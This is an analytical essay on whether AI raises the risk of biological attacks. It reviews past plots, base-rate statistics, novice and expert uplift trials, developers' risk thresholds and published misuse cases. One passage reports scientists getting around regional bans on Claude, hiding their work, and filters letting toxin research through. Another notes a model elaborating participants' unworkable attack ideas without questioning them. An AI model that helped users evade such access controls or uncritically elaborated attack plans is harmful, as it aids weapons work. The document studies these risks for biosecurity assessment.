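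But a few people do want mass death. In the 1970s a tiny group in Chicago called R.I.S.E. hoped to kill most of the human race so that a better society could start, and Aum was nearly as ambitious. A lack of motive can therefore explain why attempts are rare, but it doesn't protect against the few people who would make one. AI is unlikely to change the number of such people directly, but it could do so indirectly. Olvera suggests that large economic shifts might leave more people disgruntled enough to take an interest in such attacks, and the hoaxes of 1998 show how quickly publicity can spread an idea.

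In the Maryland database, 83.5 percent of attacks and attempts used a chemical agent and 9.9 percent a biological one. Tin and colleagues, who also counted plots, found an average of 2.2 deaths per chemical event and 0.15 per biological event. Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with long laboratory experience, who considered biological agents bad weapons. An attacker can't time or aim a virus, and can't easily protect friends from it without giving the plan away. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni asks why an angry loner would go to that trouble when he could buy a rifle.

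Some plotters have reasoned this way. Binder found 32 cases in which plotters themselves gave up on using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In 12 of them, the plotters went on to plan a conventional attack. One British couple started with ricin in 2016 and switched to a bomb. Binder suspects that many people who carried out successful conventional attacks had also looked into unconventional weapons first.

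Olvera argues that AI won't change this calculation much for now, because it also makes bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks easier. This is convincing for attackers with limited aims, who will go on choosing whatever is cheapest and most reliable. It is much less convincing for a group like R.I.S.E., because people who want to kill most of humanity have few alternatives to a pathogen, even if AI makes other kinds of attack easier.

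The best-known evidence that attackers lack skill is Aum, whose biological weapons program failed despite the group's motive, money and years of work. Binder finds that non-state attackers generally lack significant chemical or biological skills, and that sophisticated work with biological agents is extremely uncommon and limited to crimes involving insiders. However, of the 148 people in the Maryland database of perpetrators whose education is known, 105 had at least some university education, most often in medicine or pharmacy. Education is unknown for the other 393, and most of the people in the database were interested in chemicals.

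Experts disagree widely about how many people have the skill. Olvera asked two of them how many Americans have the resources to misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, and perhaps up to three times as many if private companies are included. Michael Montague, who has worked on the same question, estimated 40 to 70. They differed mainly over how hard one stage of the work is and whether colleagues would notice someone doing it.

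Even the lower estimate means that dozens of people could have done serious harm, but apparently only one American government scientist ever used such expertise to kill. People with the skill hardly ever want to carry out an attack, and the few people who do want to have almost always lacked the skill. The strongest reason to worry about AI is that a system that taught the skill well would enable people who already have the intent.

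Trials of novices in laboratories have begun to test whether AI can teach the skill. Aum's scientists may have needed only the kind of patient troubleshooting that a chatbot now offers. But they could already read the literature and still failed, so they may instead have lacked something that no written advice supplies. We can't tell which from one failed programme. Mauroni thinks that AI would help with only some of the necessary steps and leave the biggest obstacles in place.

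The police have stopped some attacks, but it is hard to say how many. Just over half of the 593 events in the Maryland database never became attacks. Some plotters were arrested and others gave up. Binder notes that the number of failed plots seems to rise and fall with enforcement, and Mauroni adds that a loner would have to tell nobody about the project for as long as it lasted. But the Rajneeshees escaped suspicion for months, and investigators took years to settle on Ivins. A database can only include plots that somebody discovered, so it can't show what share the police miss. AI might also help attackers avoid detection. Righetti treats help with planning and avoiding detection as a separate danger from help in the laboratory, because an attacker needs both.

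These reasons also depend on one another. Making biology easier may not tempt people who choose guns because guns work better. But if people choose guns because biology is too hard, AI could increase the number who try as well as the number who succeed. The abandoned plots show that at least some people considered an unconventional weapon before settling on a bomb, though Binder doesn't report how many gave up because the work was too difficult.

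### What fifty years without an epidemic can prove

Suppose that no amateur has caused an epidemic in the past 50 years. This rules out very high rates but not low ones. At an annual probability of p, the chance of 50 years without an epidemic is (1 − p)^50. The usual 95 percent limit is the value of p at which a record this clean would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^50 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8 percent

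Statisticians have a shortcut for this, the "rule of three". After n years without an event, the upper limit is about 3/n, which for 50 years gives 6 percent. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3.)

The 6 percent is the highest rate that the record does not rule out, not an estimate of the actual rate. Every lower rate fits the record better.

| Annual probability | Chance of no epidemic in 50 years |
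|---|---|
| 0.15% | 93% |
| 1% | 61% |
| 3% | 22% |
| 6% | 5% |

The first row is Righetti's estimate for lone wolves, trained or not. A clean record, with no epidemics, would be the most likely outcome at that rate, but also at a rate almost seven times as high, so it does little to distinguish the two rates. We would need a clean record of about 2,000 years to lower the upper limit to 0.15 percent on that evidence alone.

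Researchers think the true figure is far below 6 percent because they also know something about the steps that lead to an epidemic. Someone has to want to cause one, acquire the skill, avoid arrest and produce a working agent, which then has to spread. If amateurs completed all these steps about every 17 years, many more should have failed at the last one or two and left some trace.

Righetti assumes that about one in five lone-wolf attacks with a virus would grow into an epidemic. An epidemic rate of 6 percent a year would then require an attack rate of 30 percent a year, or an average of nearly four attacks between 2012 and mid-2024. The Maryland database has no attack or attempt with any pathogen in that period. If attacks were independent of one another, the chance of seeing none would be about 2 percent. It would be about 15 percent if two in five attacks grew into epidemics, the top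 of Righetti's range. So a dozen years without attempts is evidence against the highest rates, in addition to the 50 years without an epidemic. This rough calculation assumes that someone would notice a failed attack, which may be optimistic given what happened in Oregon.

The rule of three assumes that the annual probability stays the same, and it won't if AI gives many more people the necessary skill. If abilities changed sharply at the start of 2025, only about two years of the record would apply, and two years without an epidemic are compatible with any annual probability up to 78 percent. We therefore couldn't learn much about the new conditions by counting years without an epidemic, though this isn't evidence that the risk is high.

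Older evidence about how few people want mass death, and how often they prefer other weapons, would still be useful even when a chatbot can explain laboratory work, but the evidence that skill is scarce would go out of date.

People have also expected the barriers to fall before. In 1999 Tucker warned that the technical obstacles to mass-casualty terrorism were eroding, and two years later Carus thought it increasingly likely that some group would become capable of causing mass casualties with biological agents. In the quarter-century since, biotechnology has become much cheaper, but ideological attacks and plots with unconventional weapons have generally become less common. Binder finds no year since 2017 with more than ten of them. This is a fair reason to doubt claims that a new technology has put biological weapons within everyone's reach. But people with cheaper equipment and better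 manuals still had to learn the practical work by themselves, and they might not have to if an AI system can answer their questions as the work goes wrong.

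## Whether AI helps people without laboratory training

Researchers use the word "uplift" for three possible effects of AI on untrained people: better answers to biology questions, better written plans, and better work at the laboratory bench. Studies of novices have found a large improvement in answers, mixed results for plans, and an uncertain, probably modest benefit at the bench. An attacker would have to succeed at the bench, so the laboratory trials are the most relevant to the risk. But they are slow and expensive, and the only large one tested AI models from the summer of 2025.

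### Answering questions

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of hard questions about problems that come up in virus laboratories. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it picks out every true statement and no false ones. A random guess would be right about 6 percent of the time with four statements and 0.1 percent with ten. Chan and colleagues report that the leading model scored 43.8 percent, compared with 22.1 percent for virologists answering questions in their own specialties.

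A novice might not get such good answers from the same model, because it takes some knowledge to ask the right question and to notice a wrong answer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based tasks, using models from the first half of 2025. Ten had no scientific background and alternated between working with AI and with the internet alone. The other 47 had a background in science or engineering and could program, and each usually did one task, either with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

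With AI, accuracy rose about three and a half times, from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. That is a large gain, but the AI users were still wrong more than four times out of five. The headline result, that people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95 percent confidence interval, 2.63 to 6.87), is higher because it is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one.

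On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7 percent with AI and 5.1 percent without it, while experts scored 22.2 percent. Novices with AI also beat the experts on two of the three other tests that experts had taken. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so these scores don't show that a novice with a chatbot is as capable as a virologist.

Novices using AI often did worse than the AI did alone. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which covers routine laboratory knowledge, novices with AI scored 25.3 percent and the best model alone scored 49.2 percent. Most participants tried to check what the models told them, but they had little basis for deciding when to overrule a model. They were also overconfident. When AI users said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45 percent of the time. Such mistakes matter more in a laboratory than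 on a test, because a single one can waste a week of work.

AI made no clear difference on one of the eight task sets, a long design problem on which novices scored 53.4 percent with AI and 58.2 percent without it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that giving both groups the key scientific paper removed AI's main advantage, finding the right information. That explanation is plausible, but they also left out part of the participants' instructions by mistake, so this result is less reliable than the others.

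Models have improved since then. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published by the company Reflection in November 2026, gives Molecular Biology Capabilities Test scores for 13 models with downloadable weights. All 13 scored above the expert reference score of 33 percent. Reflection's own model, Beam, scored 48.5 percent, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored highest, at 59.3 percent. A model that anyone can download now scores about ten percentage points higher than the best model in the novice study did.

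It is less clear how much these scores reveal about laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduced 100 routine laboratory tasks in November 2026, points out that everyday work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. Tests built from the charts and images in scientific papers may leave these out.

### Writing plans

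Early studies of planning found little benefit from AI. In a study that RAND published in 2024, 15 teams planned a biological attack, some with the internet alone and some with a chatbot as well. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64). If the chatbot made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large 64 percent of the time. With so few teams, only a very large effect would have been statistically significant, and the models dated from the summer of 2023. An OpenAI trial with 100 participants found at most a mild benefit from GPT-4, which was also not significant.

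By 2025 the results were less reassuring. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's own trials with novices found notable uplift on acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. They also note that earlier uplift studies were very small, some with only 8 to 10 participants.

Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, ran a much larger trial on a model before its release. They recruited 527 people for exercises on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and assigned 139 to biology. The biology participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. One group planned with a search engine, another planned with AI, and a third planned without AI and then revised its plan with AI. Experts rated the plans without knowing which involved AI.

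The study found no material uplift in biology. The same method did find material uplift for radiological weapons, so it could detect an effect. However, the standard for "material" was demanding. AI had to improve a rating by at least a tenth of its scale, the improvement had to be statistically significant, and both had to hold for new plans and for revised ones. A smaller benefit, or one that appeared only in new plans, would not have counted.

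The ratings also show that an AI can explain biology well without helping to produce a plan that is likely to work. Experts judged the AI's teaching to be at expert level in 19 percent of the biology cases, but the more sceptical panel put the average chance that an AI-assisted plan would cause mass casualties at 2.6 percent. These ratings are opinions about plans that nobody carried out, so they can't show whether the AI would have helped someone recover from problems partway through.

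Reflection's report on Beam includes a small trial in which ten novices wrote plans with Beam and ten with Kimi K3. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but the median was zero in both groups. If scores can't be negative, at least six people in each group scored zero, so the higher average for Kimi K3 came from at most four people.

This comparison suits Reflection's purpose of finding out whether releasing Beam would add to the danger from models that people can already download. It can't show how much more either model helps people than a search engine does, so it doesn't measure uplift in the usual sense.

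### Working at the bench

Two trials have put novices in a real laboratory. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) ran the smaller one, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. They recruited ten employees with no laboratory experience and asked them to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein, which takes about three days. Five used only the internet, and five also had ChatGPT o1.

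Three of the five people with AI succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large favouring AI would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people with AI had succeeded, compared with either two or three without it (the paper's account of the second attempt implies two, but its stated total is three). Experts helped anyone who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap. Romero-Severson and colleagues describe the work as a pilot too small for statistical conclusions.

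The pilot showed some practical problems. An earlier version of ChatGPT, which participants could talk to and show things on video, kept telling them to press a red button on equipment that had none. The version in the trial was better, but participants complained that its long answers slowed them down.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the large trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (77 people). The companies' safety filters were off, so refusals are unlikely to explain the result. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

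Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. They received a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it, and could try as often as they liked. The tasks were harmless stand-ins for skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence, and the virus in the trial can't reproduce by itself. Assessors judged the results without knowing who had used AI.

Four participants with AI and five without it completed all three core tasks, which was the trial's main measure. Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial, also reports the success rate for each task.

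| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core task) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core task) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core task) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, although the difference in growing cells came close (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80 percent of those with AI grew cells, compared with 63 percent of those without it, a statistically significant difference. AI users also finished that task about six days earlier on average.

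AI users also made more partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed each one except the final step of assembling DNA. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so a group that starts well tends to stay ahead. A statistical model that accounts for this gave a probability of 81 to 96 percent, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

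After seeing how few people had finished, the team also combined the results from all the tasks. It estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. If the statistical model's assumptions are right, there is a 95 percent chance that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the credible interval), and an 86 percent chance that AI helps at all. This analysis is weaker evidence than the main result because the team had not planned it in advance, but it uses far more of the data.

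### What nine successes can rule out

Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks, so the main result is imprecise. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches that of the combined estimate by coincidence.) AI could therefore have reduced the chance of finishing by three quarters or more than doubled it. In percentage points, the interval runs from about 10 points worse to 7 points better.

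At that level of confidence, the result rules out mid-2025 models having made novices five or ten times as likely to finish, but it doesn't rule out a doubling. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial like this one would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting it. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the share who finished from roughly 7 percent to 17 percent, such a trial would still have failed to detect the effect about a quarter of the time.

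The trial had so little statistical power because the work was harder than expected. The team had planned for success rates of 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that experts and superforecasters had also expected higher success rates and a clear benefit from AI. It also reports that their forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after they learned the result and saw one another's forecasts.

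A few individuals could easily have changed the result. If two more AI users had finished, the AI group would have been ahead, with 7.8 percent. The same people also tended to succeed at both tasks. In the internet group, 12 percent produced the virus and 18 percent assembled the DNA. If success at one had been unrelated to success at the other, about 2 percent would have managed both, but 6.6 percent did. A handful of unusually capable people evidently accounted for most of the completions, and they fell into one group or the other by chance.

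Five people finished with only the internet, and more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, a task that specialists had expected to be difficult without a teacher. Lack of skill may therefore be a weaker barrier than the record of past attacks implies, although these participants had a laboratory, supplies and 156 hours of paid time.

### Poor skills or poor advice

The benefit may have been small because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and can't easily put into words. A novice may not recognise healthy cells even after a chatbot has described them. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that watching someone do the work was often more useful than reading about it. During the trial, AI users came to think that AI was less helpful than they had first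 believed, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

A second explanation is that the models gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes what researchers from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio learned from the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI. The researchers focused on the DNA task, the only core task on which the AI group did worse.

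Notebooks from the 60 AI users who requested materials for this task showed that 27 used the wrong materials in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method. Of the other 29, whose approach could have worked, 12 (41 percent) succeeded. Poor bench skills had looked like the main obstacle because the original analysis counted 56 of the 60 as having requested the right materials, yet only 12 succeeded. But many participants had requested a mixture of right and wrong materials.

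More people therefore failed with an unworkable approach (31) than with a workable one (17). A person can choose an approach at a computer, and AI should have been good at this task.

If better advice had given all 60 people a workable approach and 41 percent of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group (32 percent) would have completed the task, compared with 18 percent in the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who found a workable approach may also have been better at lab work. Only 18 percent of the AI group produced the virus, so better advice on DNA alone couldn't have raised the share who completed all three core tasks above 18 percent.

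The reanalysis weakens the case that the need for tacit knowledge will keep protecting us. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly worded questions better. If those mistakes caused much of the failure, a repeat of the trial could find a larger benefit even if participants were no better at hands-on work. Chan and colleagues cite another analysis that describes the tacit-knowledge barrier as overstated, but they still regard hands-on work as a substantial obstacle.

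### Newer models, more time and better users

The best reason not to rely on the 2025 trial as a guide to the present is the age of the models. The newest models available at the start were Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and participants got GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

But as models improve, their usefulness in the laboratory doesn't necessarily improve as much. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real laboratory decisions and asked them what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41 percent of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided. A one-sentence hint showed that the models had the necessary knowledge. A trained biologist could often supply such a hint, but a novice usually couldn't. Professional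 researchers also seem to get less from AI in the laboratory than elsewhere, according to a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that Hall describes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

Another objection is that eight weeks was too short. AI users had got further in most of the steps, so more of them might have finished if the trial had continued. But the internet group would also have kept learning, and nobody knows which group would have gained more. A determined attacker could spend years on the work, which would raise the chance of success with or without AI.

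The participants were also inexperienced at using AI. They had four hours of training, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although photographs might help a model identify mistakes. Heavier use of AI was not significantly associated with success at growing cells, which might suggest that inexperience with AI was not the main obstacle. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial benefit from heavier use, and people who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide such a benefit.

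Other features of the trial made it easier than a real attempt. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they could work on the tasks separately without combining them into one project. Some of the tasks were simpler than their real equivalents. The completion rates of 5 to 7 percent are therefore likely higher than novices would achieve from scratch. The benefit from AI could be larger or smaller in a real attempt, because AI might also help with the parts the trial left out.

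Righetti, one of the trial's authors, thinks we don't yet know whether such trials overstate or understate the effect of AI in the real world. In a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, he proposes running them about every six months. AI companies released four new frontier models during the eight weeks of this trial, so a separate trial for every model would be impractical. The trial cost $1.9 million, while he estimates that one leading set of biology test questions cost $2.9 million. Finding people who can run such a study is a bigger obstacle than the cost, since a team of four spent more than a year on this one.

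Active Site intends to repeat the trial, but by early December 2026 nobody appeared to have published a repeat with 2026 models. Reflection's laboratory trials of Beam were still at an early stage in November.

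## Whether AI helps trained people more, and what misuse has been seen

The novice trials leave out people who already know how to work in a laboratory, and they are the best placed to use good advice. A trained biologist might need only one missing piece of knowledge to finish something that a beginner couldn't start. Trials suggest that AI helps trained people write better plans, but nobody seems to have measured how much it helps them with laboratory work. The suspected misuse that Anthropic made public in September 2026 involved working scientists rather than amateurs.

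### Who gains more from the same advice

A trained person can ask more precise questions, is more likely to notice a wrong answer, and can carry out a right one. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (the document of test results that Anthropic published with the model) has some evidence for this. Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. Some quantities were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and others were guesses. The model also tended to understate practical obstacles until the user objected, and a novice often doesn't know when to object.

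By contrast, several experts who tried an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, independently concluded that it helps most where the user knows least. One cautioned that this may be partly an illusion, because people struggle to recognise mistakes outside their own field.

Chan and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two views. They expect specialists to gain mainly speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, while experts in neighbouring fields can use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. If so, trained biologists working just outside their speciality may gain the most.

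The usual reply is that trained people are few and hardly ever want to cause mass harm. How much this matters depends on three quantities, which Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, multiply together:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose there are 10,000 trained people and 10 million untrained ones, and that one in a million of each group makes an attempt in a given year. Suppose also that AI raises the chance that an attempt succeeds from 10 to 20 percent for the trained group, and from 0.001 to 0.01 percent for the untrained group. With these invented numbers, AI adds about one success per thousand years in each group, even though there are a thousand times as many untrained people. If trained people were ten times less likely to make an attempt, AI would add only a tenth as many successes in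 their group.

The answer therefore depends heavily on what share of each group wants to cause mass harm, which no trial of AI can measure. Past attacks are little help in estimating it, because the 2001 anthrax letters are the only prominent case that investigators attribute to an expert acting alone.

### Trials with trained biologists

OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4 included 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. AI improved the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that experts benefit more.

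Anthropic got a clearer result with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons or defence, had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure that other scientists had already published. Twelve of them used the model with its safeguards removed, and six used only the internet. The average score was 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without it, on a scale from 0 to 1, a statistically significant difference. (The total of 33 participants that sometimes appears in accounts of this trial includes ten people who used an older model and five attempts by the model alone.)

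None of the protocols was complete. Graders checked for 18 mistakes, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Protocols written with Mythos Preview contained 4.3 of these on average, and those written with the older Claude Opus 4.6 contained 6.6.

Further progress on this test could matter more than past progress did. If the 18 mistakes were equally likely and independent, the chance that a protocol contained none of them would be:

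(1 − average number of mistakes / 18)^18

This gives 0.03 percent for an average of 6.6 mistakes, 0.7 percent for 4.3, and 15 percent for 1.8, the level that Anthropic had decided in advance to treat as notable. Real mistakes tend to cluster, so these figures are only illustrative. But they show how a model could make far fewer mistakes and still produce protocols that almost always fail, and how the next improvement of similar size could then make a large practical difference. Someone with a perfect protocol would still have to do the laboratory work, which Anthropic describes as difficult even for experts.

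The model working alone, with extra software tools, averaged 4.0 fatal mistakes over only five attempts, slightly fewer than the biologists who used it. This suggests that the biologists' training added little on this task, perhaps because writing a protocol mostly tests knowledge, which the model can already supply. Training should matter more in a laboratory, where someone has to notice when a step goes wrong.

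In a separate trial, ten biologists with doctorates used Mythos Preview to plan a hypothetical biological catastrophe. Graders judged no plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They also noticed that the model sometimes added detail to a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. Every participant had AI, so the trial can't show how much the model helped.

Specialists in virology and weapons defence who tested the same model usually produced largely feasible plans. Anthropic reasonably interprets this as a sign that the model multiplies existing ability. But the company also acknowledges that experts can find such plans without AI, so some of the difference between the groups must come from the experts themselves.

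In a defensive exercise during the tests of Mythos 5.1, five teams, each with a biologist and an expert in using AI, planned how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. The biologist was a specialist in plant disease on two teams and a general microbiologist on the other three. Graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The specialists were slightly better at spotting details the model had missed. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without the model. Five teams are too few to prove much, but the result fits the idea that AI is especially useful to trained people outside their own speciality.

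All of these trials took place on paper. By mid-2026, nobody appeared to have published a laboratory trial that compared trained people with and without AI. Such a trial could be more informative than the laboratory trial with novices, which only nine people finished. A much larger share of trained people would probably finish, making a difference between the groups easier to detect.

### What the developers conclude

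Anthropic judges its models against two thresholds. The first is whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, produce and use a known chemical or biological weapon. The second concerns new weapons and expert teams.

| Model | Known weapons, people with basic training | New weapons, expert teams |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Hard to be confident, so safeguards apply | Not crossed |
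| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Treated as crossed | Not crossed, but "a much less clear judgment" |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, later in 2026 | Treated as crossed | Not crossed |

Anthropic also thinks that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. This seems to conflict with the verdict that the model did not cross the threshold for expert teams. The apparent conflict arises partly from how the company interprets that threshold, whose wording has changed. The system card for Mythos Preview defined it as the ability to "significantly help" such teams. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, the test is whether a model can replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom a team would otherwise have to recruit.

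The change was reasonable because the old wording, read literally, would cover many models that merely make scientists more productive, as Anthropic pointed out in April. But the new wording leaves a large gap, because a model could make an expert team much faster without replacing anyone in it. "Not crossed" therefore doesn't mean that the model gives experts little help. Biology experts who tested Mythos 5.1 gave it a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. None gave it a 4, the score for rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could provide.

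An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that the model probably doesn't cross the threshold for new weapons. It criticises Anthropic for relying on the opinions of possibly fewer than ten experts, and for not disclosing any check of its chemical and biological findings by an outside organisation. Both criticisms seem fair, because the conclusion depends heavily on personal judgement.

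OpenAI has been similarly cautious. In June 2025, its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* announced that upcoming models would probably reach the company's "High" level in biology. It listed help to highly skilled attackers as a concern, along with help to people with minimal expertise. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card then treated the product as High, although the company had no definitive evidence that it had reached that level. The safety overview of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, and doesn't mention it reaching that level in biology.

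Companies' verdicts are hard to compare because each company sets its own thresholds and often relies on private tests. Anterola and colleagues tried to translate the thresholds into expected harm per year. They produced a tentative figure for cyberattacks but concluded that the public evidence on biology was too limited to support one.

### The five cases from September 2026

Tests can show what a model can do, but not whether anyone would use it to develop a weapon. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which people used Claude for research that could also support biological weapons. The company believes no other firm had published such evidence about its own products.

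The users were working scientists. In four of the five cases, Anthropic found links to a military institute or to a state-supported laboratory or programme. The users had got around rules that bar people in some regions from using Claude, and some had hidden the nature of their work. Three cases concerned viruses, and the other two mainly concerned toxins, which can't spread from person to person.

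Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant to cause harm. Research that could make a pathogen more dangerous can also lead to a vaccine or an early warning of natural changes in the pathogen. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, said of one of the cases, "What we don’t know is if the research was meant to be weaponised" (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*).

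Even the scientists may not know what their work is for. The Soviet weapons programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Secrecy is also weak evidence of bad intent here, because anyone barred from a service has a reason to hide, even if their research is innocent.

Andrew Weber, a former senior US defence official who read the report before its release, told Volz that the cases were examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. That may be true, but nothing Anthropic has published establishes it. The company withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries, partly to protect scientists who may have done nothing wrong, so outsiders can't check the cases.

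Claude's help varied. In one case, the safety filters confined a researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged the help to be limited and mostly clerical. In another, a user used the much stronger Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The filters let most of the work on toxins through because Anthropic designed them to keep novices away from known weapons, not to stop trained scientists from studying new molecules. Banning accounts didn't always end the activity, and one operator was back within days.

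These cases weaken the idea that the typical misuser of AI is a lone amateur, but they can't show that amateurs are rare. Anthropic chose the most notable examples, and an amateur who openly asked for a weapon would probably have been refused, which would have made a less interesting case. The five cases also aren't typical of what scientists in those places do. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

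The argument that skilled people rarely want to kill is a good one about individuals, but the cases expose a weakness in it. A state can direct skilled people to work towards a weapon without any of them wanting mass death or even knowing the purpose of the work. However, a state programme already has experts and laboratories. Anthropic doesn't regard the cases as a sign that Claude is bringing a biological threat close.

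### Biological design models

Chatbots work mainly with language, while biological design models learn from large collections of genetic sequences or protein structures. Design models predict what shape a molecule will take or how it will behave, and some propose new molecules. The best known is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A chatbot can explain a procedure to a beginner, but a design model's output usually means little to anyone without training.

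Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that the expected division between chatbots that help novices and design models that help experts is breaking down, because general AI systems can now operate the design models. A less experienced person can therefore use tools that once required a specialist, and an expert can try many more designs.

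General models are also becoming good at design. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a task with unpublished genetic sequences that 57 people from the top end of the American job market had already attempted. On average, the model scored in the top quarter of the human range, but below the best person. Outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1, a newer model, estimate that the people had two to ten times the resources it had on this task, so the test may understate what current models can do.

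In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported the first working viruses with complete genomes written by AI. They tested about 300 designs to find 16 that worked. The team started from a small, well-studied natural virus. The new viruses infect bacteria and can't infect people.

That experiment showed that a model can design an entire working genome, but not that a model could do the same for a virus that infects people or that an amateur could repeat the work. Trained scientists chose the designs and tested them in a well-equipped laboratory, and about 95 percent failed. So far, design models mainly extend what trained people with laboratories can do.

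### Faster research and more accidents

Most scientists have good intentions, but they can still cause accidents. The number of accidents depends on how many experiments people do and how often an experiment goes wrong. AI could increase the number of experiments by speeding up the reading, planning, analysis and grant writing that go with them. In one of its five cases, Anthropic mentions that serious laboratory accidents could happen whatever the researcher intended.

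The increase may be modest for now, because AI seems to speed up other parts of research more than laboratory work. If laboratory work is what limits research, faster planning produces more ideas but not many more experiments. But AI could also help biologists move into neighbouring fields, where they may be unfamiliar with the hazards and its answers may not mention them.

AI could also make each experiment safer, for example by checking plans for hazards, improving training, or controlling robots that handle dangerous material in place of people. No one knows which effect will be larger. The most recent detailed accident figures from the United States and Canada cover 2024, before Anthropic released any of the Claude models discussed here.

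A small percentage increase in the number of experiments could still matter. Gryphon Scientific's work implies roughly 320 to 320,000 expected deaths a year worldwide from accidents in research on potentially pandemic influenza. If AI increased the number of such experiments by 10 percent and nothing else changed, expected deaths would rise by 32 to 32,000 a year.

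## Estimates of how much AI adds to the probability of an epidemic

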